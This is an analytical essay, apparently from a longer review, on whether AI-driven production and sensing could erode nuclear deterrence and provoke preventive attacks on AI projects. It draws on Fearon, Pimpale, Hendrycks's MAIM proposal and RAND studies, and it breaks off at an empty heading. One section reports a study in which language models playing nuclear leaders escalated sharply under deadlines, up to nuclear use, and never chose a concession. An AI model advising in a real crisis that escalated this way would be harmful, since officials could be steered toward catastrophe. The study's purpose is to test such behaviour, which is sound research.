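Suppose B has 300 warheads. A destroys 95 per cent of them before B can launch, and A's missile defences stop 90 per cent of the rest. Fifteen warheads survive the strike, and on average 1.5 of them reach their targets:

$$300 \times (1-0.95) \times (1-0.90) = 1.5$$

If each warhead's fate is independent of the others, the chance that at least one arrives is about 78 per cent. Changing the figures gives these results:

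| B's warheads | Share A destroys before launch | Share of the rest A intercepts | Average number that arrive | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 90% | 1.5 | 78% |
| 300 | 90% | 90% | 3 | 95% |
| 300 | 95% | 50% | 7.5 | Over 99% |
| 300 | 99% | 90% | 0.3 | 26% |
| 300 | 99% | 99% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 1,500 | 95% | 90% | 7.5 | Over 99% |
| 30 | 95% | 90% | 0.15 | 14% |

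To reduce the chance that any of 300 warheads gets through to 1 per cent, A would need to succeed about 99.4 per cent of the time at each stage. A's tanks and drones improve its odds only if they can find warheads or shoot them down.

The warheads' fates would not be independent, because if A fails to find one submarine, every warhead on it survives. For the same average number of arriving warheads, this makes complete success more likely than the table implies, but failure worse. An average of 1.5 could mean a one-in-ten chance that fifteen warheads arrive and a nine-in-ten chance that none do.

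A also has to trust its own figures. Suppose its analysts report 99 per cent at both stages, but there is a one-in-five chance that they are wrong and the true figures are 95 and 90 per cent. The chance that at least one warhead arrives is then about 18 per cent instead of 3 per cent, and most of that risk comes from the chance that the analysts are wrong.

Fearon thinks A could do little to reduce this uncertainty. Air traffic operators can learn from running their system every day, but a disarming strike happens once, against an enemy trying to spoil it, and depends on thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse together under real conditions. AI could improve the simulations, but A would have no good way to check whether they had become more accurate or just more convincing.

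Experts disagree about how much risk is enough to deter an attack. Press, in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, describes optimists who think even a small chance of retaliation will stop most rational leaders. Pessimists reply that deterrence also has to work on an aggressive or desperate leader in the middle of a war. Nearly all nuclear states have sided with the pessimists when planning their own forces. China was the exception for years, but it has since begun building a force with which it could be sure of retaliating.

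### What the defender can do, and what nuclear threats leave exposed

B would also respond as A's weapons improved. Fearon lists many countermeasures, and several don't require advanced AI. B can move its weapons around, hide them among decoys and choose between plans using a method no computer can predict, such as a coin toss in a closed room. It can keep the computers that control its nuclear forces off outside networks (*air-gapping*). It can also use missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver warheads without missiles.

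A cyberattack on B's communications would probably disable them only temporarily, so A would still have to destroy B's weapons or overthrow B's government. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of B's leaders. He doubts such an AI is possible, and thinks that if it were, nuclear weapons might not be among the world's five biggest problems.

Karl Mueller's essay in the same volume discusses attacks on AI projects, which have much in common with attacks on A's first weapons factories. Mueller thinks nuclear arsenals may do much to discourage large attacks of this kind, because leaders take even a small chance of catastrophe seriously. But a threat to retaliate with nuclear weapons for a computer virus or a mysterious fire is not believable. Somewhere below open bombing, an attacker can act with little fear of a nuclear response, especially if nobody can prove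 who did it.

He therefore recommends combining three approaches. A state can protect its projects by hardening them, hiding them and building spares, which costs money up front and may slow the projects down. It can threaten to punish an attacker, which requires knowing who attacked. It can also reassure its rival by sharing technology, being open about its work, or even leaving some of its own facilities exposed. These approaches can conflict, since a state that leaves its data centres exposed to reassure a rival can't also protect them fully.

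So even if nuclear weapons deter A from invading B, they may not deter B from secretly sabotaging A's first factory. Fearon's argument is mainly about conquest and open coercion, and it is much stronger for those than for secret sabotage.

### More accurate weapons and better sensors

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that technology is making it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear arsenals. A shorter version, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, puts the chance that one warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened missile silo at about 9 per cent in 1985 and about 90 per cent in 2017. If an attacker had aimed one warhead at each of 200 silos, about 182 silos would have survived in 1985 and about 20 in 2017. Greater accuracy also makes warheads less likely to interfere with one another, so attackers can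 now aim more of them at each silo.

Accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller warheads, which could kill far fewer civilians. Press thinks this might make leaders less reluctant to try a disarming strike, though smaller warheads would not protect the attacker's own cities if the strike failed.

Hidden weapons are harder for an attacker to target, but Lieber and Press think hiding them is becoming more difficult too. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and AI helps analysts pick out moving targets. Submarines have not always been safe either. According to the Belfer Center brief, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during some periods of the Cold War.

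Lieber and Press think states can still protect their arsenals, but that strong states will manage this much more easily than weak ones. This counts against Fearon's use of North Korea as an example. In the table, the strike that would probably fail against 300 warheads has an 86 per cent chance of complete success against 30. Such odds might still deter most leaders, but retaliation would be far from assured.

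### The price of stopping a missile

Fast production would matter most if it made missile defence cheap. The *cost-exchange ratio* compares what one side pays for another weapon with what the other side must pay to neutralize it. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives an example in which a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million. B can then defeat A's defences by building more missiles. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while B's missiles still cost $1 million, A could outbuild B instead.

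Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. His argument requires one state to have a large lead in AI, so that only its costs fall. He expects most of the savings to come from automating design, testing, paperwork and management, so the argument doesn't require better robots.

But his own illustration requires a hundredfold cut, from $10 million per interceptor to $100,000. A tenfold cut would only bring the price down to $1 million, the same as the missile's.

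Pimpale's evidence on spending also doesn't fully support his argument. At two American rocket companies, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of that for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of only two to three, because the rest goes on building and launching the rockets. He replies that parts are expensive partly because of the design and testing behind them. A device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, though its materials may cost only a few thousand. That makes a tenfold cut conceivable, but a hundredfold cut probably requires automated factories as well.

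In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale sets the scenario between 2032 and 2038. He says the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success, and imagines a future defence with about 100,000 in orbit. Those would cost $10 billion at $100,000 each, or $1 trillion at $10 million each.

Going from 44 interceptors to 100,000 takes about eleven doublings. If A's factories doubled every week and it could launch the interceptors as quickly as it built them, this would take under three months. With a doubling time of a year, it would take eleven years. Self-replicating production would therefore make Pimpale's case much stronger than he presents it, as long as B couldn't use such production too.

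Pimpale estimates that once a country's AI lead was large enough, it would need two to five years to gain the ability to disarm its rival. He puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. If the gap stayed that small, China would have equally good AI long before the United States finished building. Pimpale expects that the gap could widen as governments guard their secrets and AI speeds up its own development. He may be right, but his conclusion depends on the gap widening at least as much as on the price of interceptors.

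### A century of submarine research in ten years

Cheap interceptors would be most useful to A if it could also find B's submarines, since it could then destroy them and leave few warheads to intercept. In *AI and International Security*, a paper for OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040, the technology would have advanced as much as it otherwise would in a century. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class nuclear-missile submarines. Before the last one first went to sea, sensing technology would already be fifty years beyond what planners would have expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

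Three NATO countries and Russia rely on submarines that are hard to find, and a navy cannot redesign a fleet every few years. A submarine that would be hard to find when its design is finished might become easy to find before it enters service.

The tenfold figure is hypothetical. Pruet and colleagues avoid predicting dates or capabilities, and in February 2026 they found that systematic research on how much frontier AI speeds up science was still scarce. They mention the search for better superconductors, which could make magnetic sensors more practical at sea, but report no confirmed breakthrough.

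Their scenario also speeds up only research on finding submarines. If research on hiding them went ten times faster too, the outcome would be much less clear. Even with a perfect sensor design, A would have to build enough sensors to watch the oceans, and B might notice the work. B is therefore in the most danger when only A has both faster research and faster production.

### Four ways to restore deterrence

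B could build more warheads. In the original example, increasing B's arsenal from 300 warheads to 1,500 raises the average number that arrive from 1.5 to 7.5. The effect could be larger, because a missile defence has a limited number of interceptors. Suppose A had 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of destroying its target. If fifteen warheads survived the first strike, A could fire about three interceptors at each, and about 1.5 warheads would get through. If thirty survived, about ten would get through.

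China was already expanding its arsenal several years ago. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) expected it to double from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years, and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. A larger arsenal need not make a crisis more dangerous if B hides and disperses it, but it may alarm A if the new missiles could destroy A's own forces. If interceptors become much cheaper than missiles, B will also fall further behind the more it spends on missiles.

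Decoys are a cheaper answer. Suppose each of B's fifteen surviving warheads flies with nine decoys that A can't tell from warheads. A then has to stop 150 objects with 44 interceptors, and about 12.6 of the fifteen warheads get through. Decoys also make the two sides' spending about equal again. If each $1 million missile carries one warhead and nine very cheap decoys, A needs ten interceptors at $100,000 each to stop it. Decoys add little danger in a crisis because they can't destroy anything. But Press notes possible progress in telling decoys from warheads, so B couldn't be sure they would keep working.

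B could also use means of delivery that avoid missile defences. Fearon points to Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing, and links it partly to Russian worries about American missile defence. He also suggests that a state might hide weapons near or inside its rival's territory before a war. Hidden weapons would preserve deterrence even against a perfect missile shield, but they would be very dangerous. If A found one during a crisis, it could easily take it for the start of an attack, and B's leaders would have less control over weapons that were far from home.

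*Launch on warning* means firing when sensors indicate an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. If B could do this, A could not count on destroying B's missiles on the ground, however accurate A's weapons were. If B launched 100 of its 300 single-warhead missiles in time, about ten warheads would arrive even if A intercepted 90 per cent.

Launch on warning is the most dangerous of the four in a crisis, because B's leaders would have only minutes to decide and could not undo a mistake. It recreates Schelling's spiral of false alarms, but with nuclear weapons.

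It is probably also the quickest response. New submarines take years to build, but a government that already has missiles and early-warning sensors could change its launch policy with an order. If A's defences or sensors were doubling every month, B might have no time for the safer options. Fast production could therefore make nuclear war more likely without giving the side that strikes first an advantage.

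In a November 2025 interview with Rodriguez, the researchers Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy similarly argued that even if AI leaves deterrence intact, it could lead to arms races, riskier nuclear postures and dangerously short response times. Fearon also thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about two frightened states in a crisis.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

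The price of missile defence is probably the easiest indicator to track. Pimpale's case would look much stronger if a state could stop a missile and all its decoys for less than its rival paid to add them. It would look weaker if AI-designed interceptors entered service and still cost several times as much as the missiles they were meant to stop.

Tests would help if they involved many warheads and decoys at once and the crews didn't know when the attack was coming. But high reliability is hard to prove. A would need about 300 successful interceptions in a row to be 95 per cent confident that its defences stop at least 99 per cent of warheads. Even then, B might use a decoy that A had never seen.

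Submarine detection is harder to judge from outside, because a navy that could find its rival's submarines would try to keep that secret. If several nuclear states moved warheads off their submarines or began spending heavily on other ways to deliver them, those states would probably have evidence that submarines were becoming easier to find. Continued spending on submarines would be weaker evidence that they are safe, since governments often keep large programmes going for other reasons.

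Pimpale's scenario also becomes more plausible if one country stays years ahead in AI and can turn new designs into working weapons much faster than its rivals. If rivals catch up within months, the leader's costs will not stay lower for long. Pruet and colleagues call for large, careful studies of how much AI speeds up science, which would at least replace the hypothetical factor of ten with a measured one.

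Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. It would therefore be a bad sign if more nuclear states adopted launch on warning, even if nobody had built a cheap interceptor or located an enemy submarine.

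## The view that the side falling behind in AI would attack first

Leaders who fear a technology can act before anyone has built it. In the examples so far, B watches A's factories double and decides whether to bomb them. B could instead attack the AI project that would design those factories, before A has any new weapons.

Suppose A and B have equal forces today. A's AI will be able to design and run self-replicating factories in a year, and B's AI is six months behind. If the factories double every month, A will have 64 times as many as B when B opens its first. If they double every two years, A will have only 1.19 times as many, which B can probably tolerate. A's lead in AI is the same in both cases, so B's decision whether to attack first depends on how fast it expects production to grow.

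With monthly doubling, B has an even chance of winning a war now and almost no chance in eighteen months, once A's new weapons far outnumber the old ones. A shift that large easily meets Powell's condition for a preventive war, unless war would be very destructive. The targets B would attack are also easier to reach now, because A has a limited number of data centres but may later have thousands of factories.

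### A threat to sabotage any bid for dominance

The best-known version of this argument is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a report by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They think A's project threatens B's survival whether it goes well or badly, because B would face either a rival that controls a superintelligent AI or a superintelligent AI that A has lost control of. They predict that states "will act to disable threatening AI projects" rather than wait for a rival to use superintelligence against them (quoted by the RAND researcher Mazarr in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*).

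The first half of this argument does not depend on A being hostile. B could trust A's government completely and still want to stop A's project if B thought A's engineers were careless.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to use this danger to keep the peace. Under their proposal, *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), each great power would know that its rivals would sabotage any attempt to dominate the world through AI, so none would try. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* sets out the same reasoning. It mentions responses ranging from covert interference to physical damage, and claims that states are already approaching such a balance. Their strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and investing enough to avoid falling behind.

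The deterrent works only if sabotage is likely to succeed. Suppose A values the present balance at 50 points, a successful bid for dominance at 90 and a sabotaged bid at 30. If $q$ is the chance that B's sabotage succeeds, A holds back when

$$90(1-q) + 30q < 50, \quad \text{which means} \quad q > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

If B could stop the project only half the time, A would go ahead.

B's threat to sabotage A's project is in one respect easier to believe than a threat of nuclear retaliation. A state that has already lost its cities gains little by destroying its enemy's. If B's threat failed to deter A, B could still gain by carrying it out, because the sabotage might prevent the outcome B feared.

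### Preventing a monopoly or keeping one

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) reach a different conclusion about who would attack. They identify variables that shape the pressure for preventive war and apply them to AGI in three scenarios. They assume rapid technical progress and ask how it would affect relations between states.

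They think war is unlikely, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions.

The second conclusion makes sense given what each attacker would know. If B attacks to prevent A's monopoly, it is acting on a forecast about a machine that doesn't exist. If A already has AGI and B is two months from getting it, A has seen what the technology can do, may have better weapons, and knows that its advantage is about to shrink.

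A's attack would still be preventive, because A would expect its relative power to decline. "The side falling behind" can mean the side with less AI today or the side that expects to become weaker relative to its rival. The case for preventive war is about the side that expects to become weaker.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) put Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme on how likely preventive conflict is, and Burdette and Demelash at the other. The two positions are a little closer than that, because a threat of sabotage that deterred perfectly would never have to be carried out. But MAIM needs states to be willing to attack, and Burdette and Demelash doubt that they often would be.

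In "Racing toward clarity", an essay in RAND's volume on the AGI race, the political scientist Sarah Kreps considers the uncertain period before AGI arrives and argues that accelerating AGI development could enhance strategic stability. A shorter period of uncertainty would give a frightened government less time to make a mistake. If the chance of an attack were 2 per cent each month, the total risk would be about 38 per cent over two years and 11 per cent over six months.

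That calculation assumes that faster development would not raise the monthly risk. If the monthly risk rose to 8 per cent, the total risk over six months would be about 39 per cent. Faster development would also shift more power between one round of talks and the next, making Powell's condition for war easier to meet. I doubt speeding up would help unless it also made each side's progress much easier for the other to see.

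### Too early to be sure, too late to succeed

B has to notice the danger while it can still respond. According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, China would probably have time to notice and respond to a rapid American advance if it took months to years. A large breakthrough in algorithms could catch China by surprise, but such a breakthrough would be surprising given how steady progress has been.

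B could notice A's progress and still not know when to attack. Mazarr argues that superintelligence will come from a thousand small steps and will reach some fields long before others, so B would find no obvious line for A to cross. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong.

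The side falling behind would find it difficult to time an attack. As its rival's AI project advances, the lagging side becomes more confident that the project will lead to domination, but an attack becomes less likely to stop it.

| Stage of A's project | B's estimate that it leads to domination | Chance that an attack stops it | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 90% | 9 points |
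| Middle | 50% | 50% | 25 points |
| Late | 95% | 5% | About 5 points |

If an attack would do B more than 25 points of harm, B should never attack. If it would do 15 points of harm, B should attack only in the middle, when it still thinks there is an even chance that A's project is no threat. If a government waited until it was nearly certain of the threat, an attack would by then be almost useless.

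Even a successful strike might not gain the attacker much time. Mazarr doubts that either the United States or China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Suppose B destroys 60 of A's 100 equally powerful data centres. If A's next training run would have taken four months, it now takes ten on the remaining computers, so B has gained six months. If B started a year behind, it is now at war and still six months behind.

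A's engineers, designs and copies of its software would probably survive too, so A could rebuild faster than it built the first time. Once A's AI can run factories that make chips and robots, destroying half of them would delay A only by the time the rest take to double. The delay is most useful if B can do something with it, for example catch up or get A to accept inspections. Otherwise the war would mainly postpone what B feared.

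### What leaders would have to believe

Rendall and colleagues think states might not attack in time because their leaders wouldn't take the danger seriously. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and politicians without evidence or experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. That makes a preventive war less likely, but the same complacency could also lead leaders to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI.

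Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, discusses Burdette and Demelash's work in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*. They ask whether the AI race makes war more likely, and he answers that it does if people believe in powerful AI. In his view, advisers who explain to a government how much AI could change the world may therefore also be giving it a reason to attack. Keeping governments ignorant would hardly solve the problem, because they could still find out suddenly during a crisis, with no plans and nobody to call.

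Policymakers' beliefs about war matter as well as their beliefs about AI. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that armies adapt to each other, so even a perfect intelligence would find few easy victories. It concludes that preventive conflict over AGI should be unlikely to the extent that policymakers accept this. A government that expected an easy victory might attack even if the essay were right about war.

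American politicians have made statements that could encourage a rival to believe the opposite. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also quote a commission set up by Congress, which in 2024 recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Both statements present AI as a contest with one winner. A government that expected to lose could conclude that it should attack, though neither statement says so.

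Rendall and colleagues don't think China is obviously racing to superintelligence, at least judging by its public statements and actions. Mazarr writes that neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to think a moment is coming when it might have to attack. American officials assume that their country is ahead and can stay ahead. He says most reports of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

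This is fairly good evidence that neither side is now close to a preventive attack over AI. It is weaker evidence about a future crisis, because beliefs can change faster than data centres can be moved. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be most likely to risk war if it could see that its rival's AIs were rapidly improving themselves. But by then an attack might be too late to stop them.

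The side falling behind might also misjudge who controls the technology. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, as an extension of American state power. If a company made a breakthrough, its government's promise not to build such a system might not reassure rivals.

### The risk of nuclear retaliation

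China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war with the other to stop what looks like harmless computer work. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again if it expected its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

In the example above, an attack in the middle stage avoids an expected loss of 25 points. Suppose B counts a nuclear war as a loss of 1,000 points. Even if the attack did B no other harm, B should attack only if it thinks the chance of it leading to nuclear war is below 2.5 per cent. The chance might be that low for covert sabotage, but almost certainly not for bombing a hundred data centres in the territory of a nuclear power.

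Now suppose B thinks domination by A would be as bad as a nuclear war, so both are losses of 1,000 points. The same attack now avoids an expected loss of 250 points, and B could accept up to a 25 per cent chance of nuclear war. A large part of the disagreement about preventive attack is probably about how bad domination would be. Comparing superintelligence with the arrival of the conquistadors, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do, gives the side falling behind a reason to accept very high risks.

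How bad A's domination would be for B depends on whether B's nuclear weapons would still deter A. IAPS, like Fearon, thinks even superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. If B believes this, it may expect A's lead to leave it poorer and weaker but not conquered, which gives it much less reason to start a war. An argument that AI could disarm a nuclear state can therefore make that state more likely to attack, even if the argument is wrong.

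The side falling behind could also attack outside the leader's own territory. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China and the United States already dispute its status. Rendall and colleagues worry that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. A government might find a confrontation over a long-standing dispute easier to justify than an attack on a rival's data centres.

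### Threats, resilience and restraint

Threatening sabotage is one way to deal with the lagging side's fear. Mazarr mainly objects that it would keep both sides permanently ready to start a war over evidence that neither can interpret. Each would watch the other's laboratories with an intensity "verging on paranoia", and any misunderstanding could set off an attack. The threat also gives each side a reason to move faster, since a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might be able to stop the strike.

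He also thinks MAIM misapplies the lesson of the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because both sides had a second-strike capability, whereas MAIM would base the balance on the threat of striking first.

I find this objection persuasive for open attacks, but less so for minor covert sabotage, which might slow a project without starting a war. However, sabotage mild enough to avoid a war may not stop a determined leader. In the example above, A would ignore any threat with less than a two-thirds chance of success.

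Frelinger and Mueller instead propose making attacks less useful. Under their *AGI Rideout* strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, even if those forces changed quickly. They want the country to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and to keep as many options as possible open for later leaders, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

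Mazarr's own proposal is similar, but it also includes formal commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress.

The main problem with resilience is that protecting a leader's data centres also protects its lead. If A becomes impossible to sabotage, B loses its last way of stopping a project it fears, and B could anticipate this. Suppose an attack today would delay A by six months, but an attack next year, after A has hardened its sites, would delay it by only one month. A's defensive programme then gives B a reason to attack this year.

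Resilience works better if B has it too. If A cannot conquer or cripple B during a period of weakness, B has less to fear from being second. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, compares AI competition to an event that rewards stamina and argues that national strategy should centre on resilience and risk management. A laggard that saw the race this way would have a reason to keep competing instead of attacking. But protecting its power grid would not let it survive a 64-to-one disadvantage in forces, so this remedy depends heavily on production not doubling too fast.

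Patell and Guest propose that the leader show *restraint*. The United States would commit itself not to threaten the survival of other countries, even if AI later gave it the power to do so. They discuss two broad methods:

- **Costly signals** make a promise expensive to break or to fake. For example, a government might stake its reputation on a public pledge.
- **Foreclosure guarantees** make the threatening action very difficult or impossible, whatever the government later wants.

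A faces the same difficulty as Powell's rising state. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift problem*. A loss of reputation might deter A today but seem trivial once A could dominate the world. A also has a *type shift problem* because its leaders may be replaced or change their minds. B may think the present government is sincere and still not trust the next one.

Restraint becomes easier if B is uncertain whether A will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, a 50 per cent chance that A will get it if so, and a 50 per cent chance that A would then use it to destroy B's independence. B then sees a 12.5 per cent chance of losing its independence this way. If B would attack at anything above 10 per cent, A only needs to lower B's estimate of the third chance from 50 to 40 per cent. If B were certain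 that the advantage was possible and that A would get it, A would have to lower that estimate to 10 per cent.

Patell and Guest also point out that the promise may not have to last forever. If B expects to catch up in five years, five years of credible restraint might be enough. They claim only that governments should consider restraint alongside the other options, not that it is the best one. I think such a promise is the most direct answer to B's fear of A, but even a fully credible one would not help if B's main fear was that A would lose control of its AI.

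That fear could give the two sides a reason to cooperate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, uses game theory to study the race and finds that shared risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. Rendall and colleagues suggest joint research on AI safety, which would make whoever finished first more likely to know how to control the result. Cooperation could start with the AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026. But to address the power shift problem, the dialogue would have to produce commitments that a much stronger A could not easily drop.

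### Simulated crises with and without a deadline

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which teams play the governments and technology firms in an AI race. The game's developers say that, in play, governments that see themselves as falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative AI. The developers have grown more concerned about this.

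Players may attack because they find the idea convincing, or because war makes a board game more exciting. Still, the result shows that people who think through such a race can arrive at the idea of preventive attack with little prompting.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a more detailed game, in which language models acted as the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose what to actually do. Both sides moved at the same time.

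The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score of up to 1,000 for how far it escalated the conflict, but showed the models only descriptions of the actions, not the scores. The game also had a small chance of replacing a chosen action with a more extreme one, to represent accidents.

Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a stated deadline. The models' records against each other were very different in the two kinds of game:

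| Model | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. Its median peak escalation score rose from 175 in open-ended games, a level at which states threaten to use nuclear weapons but don't use them, to 900 in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. In one game it showed restraint for eighteen turns and then launched a large nuclear attack just before time ran out.

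The side falling behind in AI is in a similar position if it thinks it has until a certain date to stop its rival. Without a deadline, it can accept a small setback and hope to recover. Once it believes that defeat will soon be final, it has much less to gain from restraint.

The sample is small, however. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games against other models, all six would have been in games with a deadline about 3 per cent of the time. Pure luck is therefore unlikely, but the 3 per cent figure understates its probability, because GPT-5.2 stands out partly for how much its results changed. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as a fight for a regime's survival, and acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario.

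Three turns ended in all-out nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. The accident rule caused the other two, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Both choices were extreme, but neither was a decision to destroy the other side's society.

Some scenarios tested the laggard's reasoning more directly by having a rising power face a declining one. In every such game, Payne found models arguing that they should act before the balance shifted. But the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again, so the models may largely have been repeating the premise, which makes this weaker support for preventive war than it seems.

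Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, but no model chose any of them in any game, not even a minimal concession. Nuclear threats also usually failed, with the opponent backing down only about a quarter of the time after a nuclear-level action.

Real governments, by contrast, have often made concessions, and none has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Payne cites an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were also very sensitive to how the researchers described the crisis. So we can't use Payne's rates of nuclear use to estimate what a president would do.

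The deadline in an AI race would also be less clear than in the game. Payne's models were told which turn was the last, but B's leaders would have only their analysts' estimate, and the date might pass without anything happening. They would also have to persuade ministers and generals, who might doubt the estimate or refuse to act on it. All of this should make a government slower to attack than a model playing alone.

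A government might, however, ask a language model for advice during such a crisis. Payne notes that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring how AI could support their decisions. GPT-5.2 looked cautious, even passive, in open-ended games. Officials who had tested it only in that setting could have badly misjudged what it would recommend when they told it time was running out.

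## How fast weapons production could double

Nobody has built a self-replicating factory, so estimates of how fast one could double must rely on the prices of today's machines and on past weapons booms. Most of this evidence suggests a doubling time of about eight months to two years. That is much slower than the weekly or ten-day doubling that makes a short head start decisive.

### Two estimates from today's prices

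Davidson and Hadshar suppose that robots and machinery stay as they are but that cheap AI can control them as well as people control their own bodies. They then estimate the initial doubling time in two ways.

The first treats American manufacturing as one big factory that could make more of itself. In 2022 it had about $5.4 trillion worth of buildings and equipment. It produced about $2.6 trillion of *value added*, which is the value of its output minus what it paid for materials and services. If it made nothing but new buildings and equipment, it would need about two years to match what it started with:

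$$\frac{5.4}{2.6} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}$$

Davidson and Hadshar mistakenly give both totals in billions of dollars instead of trillions, and their printed formula divides value added by capital when it should divide capital by value added. The printed formula would give 0.48, which is a growth rate per year, not a number of years. Their worked example divides correctly, so a $1 billion factory that produces $0.5 billion a year takes two years to double.

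The doubling time is 2.1 years only if the new machines sit idle until the whole set is ready. If each machine started making more machines as soon as it was built, the doubling time would be $\ln 2 \times 2.1$, or about 1.4 years. The doubling time for real factories would fall between the two, because a half-built factory produces nothing.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the figure in both directions. The doubling time could be longer because complex factories often take more than a year to build and the estimate ignores the cost of human labour. But automated factories can run day and night, and they think AI managers could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is roughly a year or less.

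That factor of two to four affects the result most and is also the least certain part of the estimate. It comes from comparing average workers and firms with the best ones, and those gains may not carry over to a factory without workers. The estimate also covers only manufacturing, but mines, power stations and railways would have to double too.

The second estimate asks how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction. Such a robot costs about $100,000. American manual workers earn about $40,000 a year, and Davidson and Hadshar suppose that a robot could do six times as much: three times because it never goes home, and twice because AI would direct it as well as the best workers. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year:

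$$\frac{100{,}000}{240{,}000} \approx 0.42 \text{ years, or five months}$$

They print this ratio upside down as well.

Davidson and Hadshar consider five months too short because the $100,000 price assumes the maker can use existing factory space. Owners normally spread the cost of a factory over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, makers would need a whole new set of factories every year, and the factory cost per robot would rise about tenfold. Builders would also have to put up factories in weeks instead of the year or two it takes now. These problems mostly disappear at a doubling time of about two years, so they settle on one to two years. They then cut that to about a year or less, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

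*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses nearly the same figures and also finds that a robot could pay for itself in under six months. Its example for factories is slower. If automated factories could copy themselves in two years but put a quarter of their capacity into other goods, their number would double about every two and a half years.

Davidson and Hadshar give inconsistent estimates of the initial doubling time, with their main text putting it on the order of a year and the end of their appendix at "a few years". They call the work a rough research note, so it would be unwise to rely on the difference. Both estimates are faster than the world's stock of robots has doubled so far. Its last doubling took six years, though solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

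### From a year to a week

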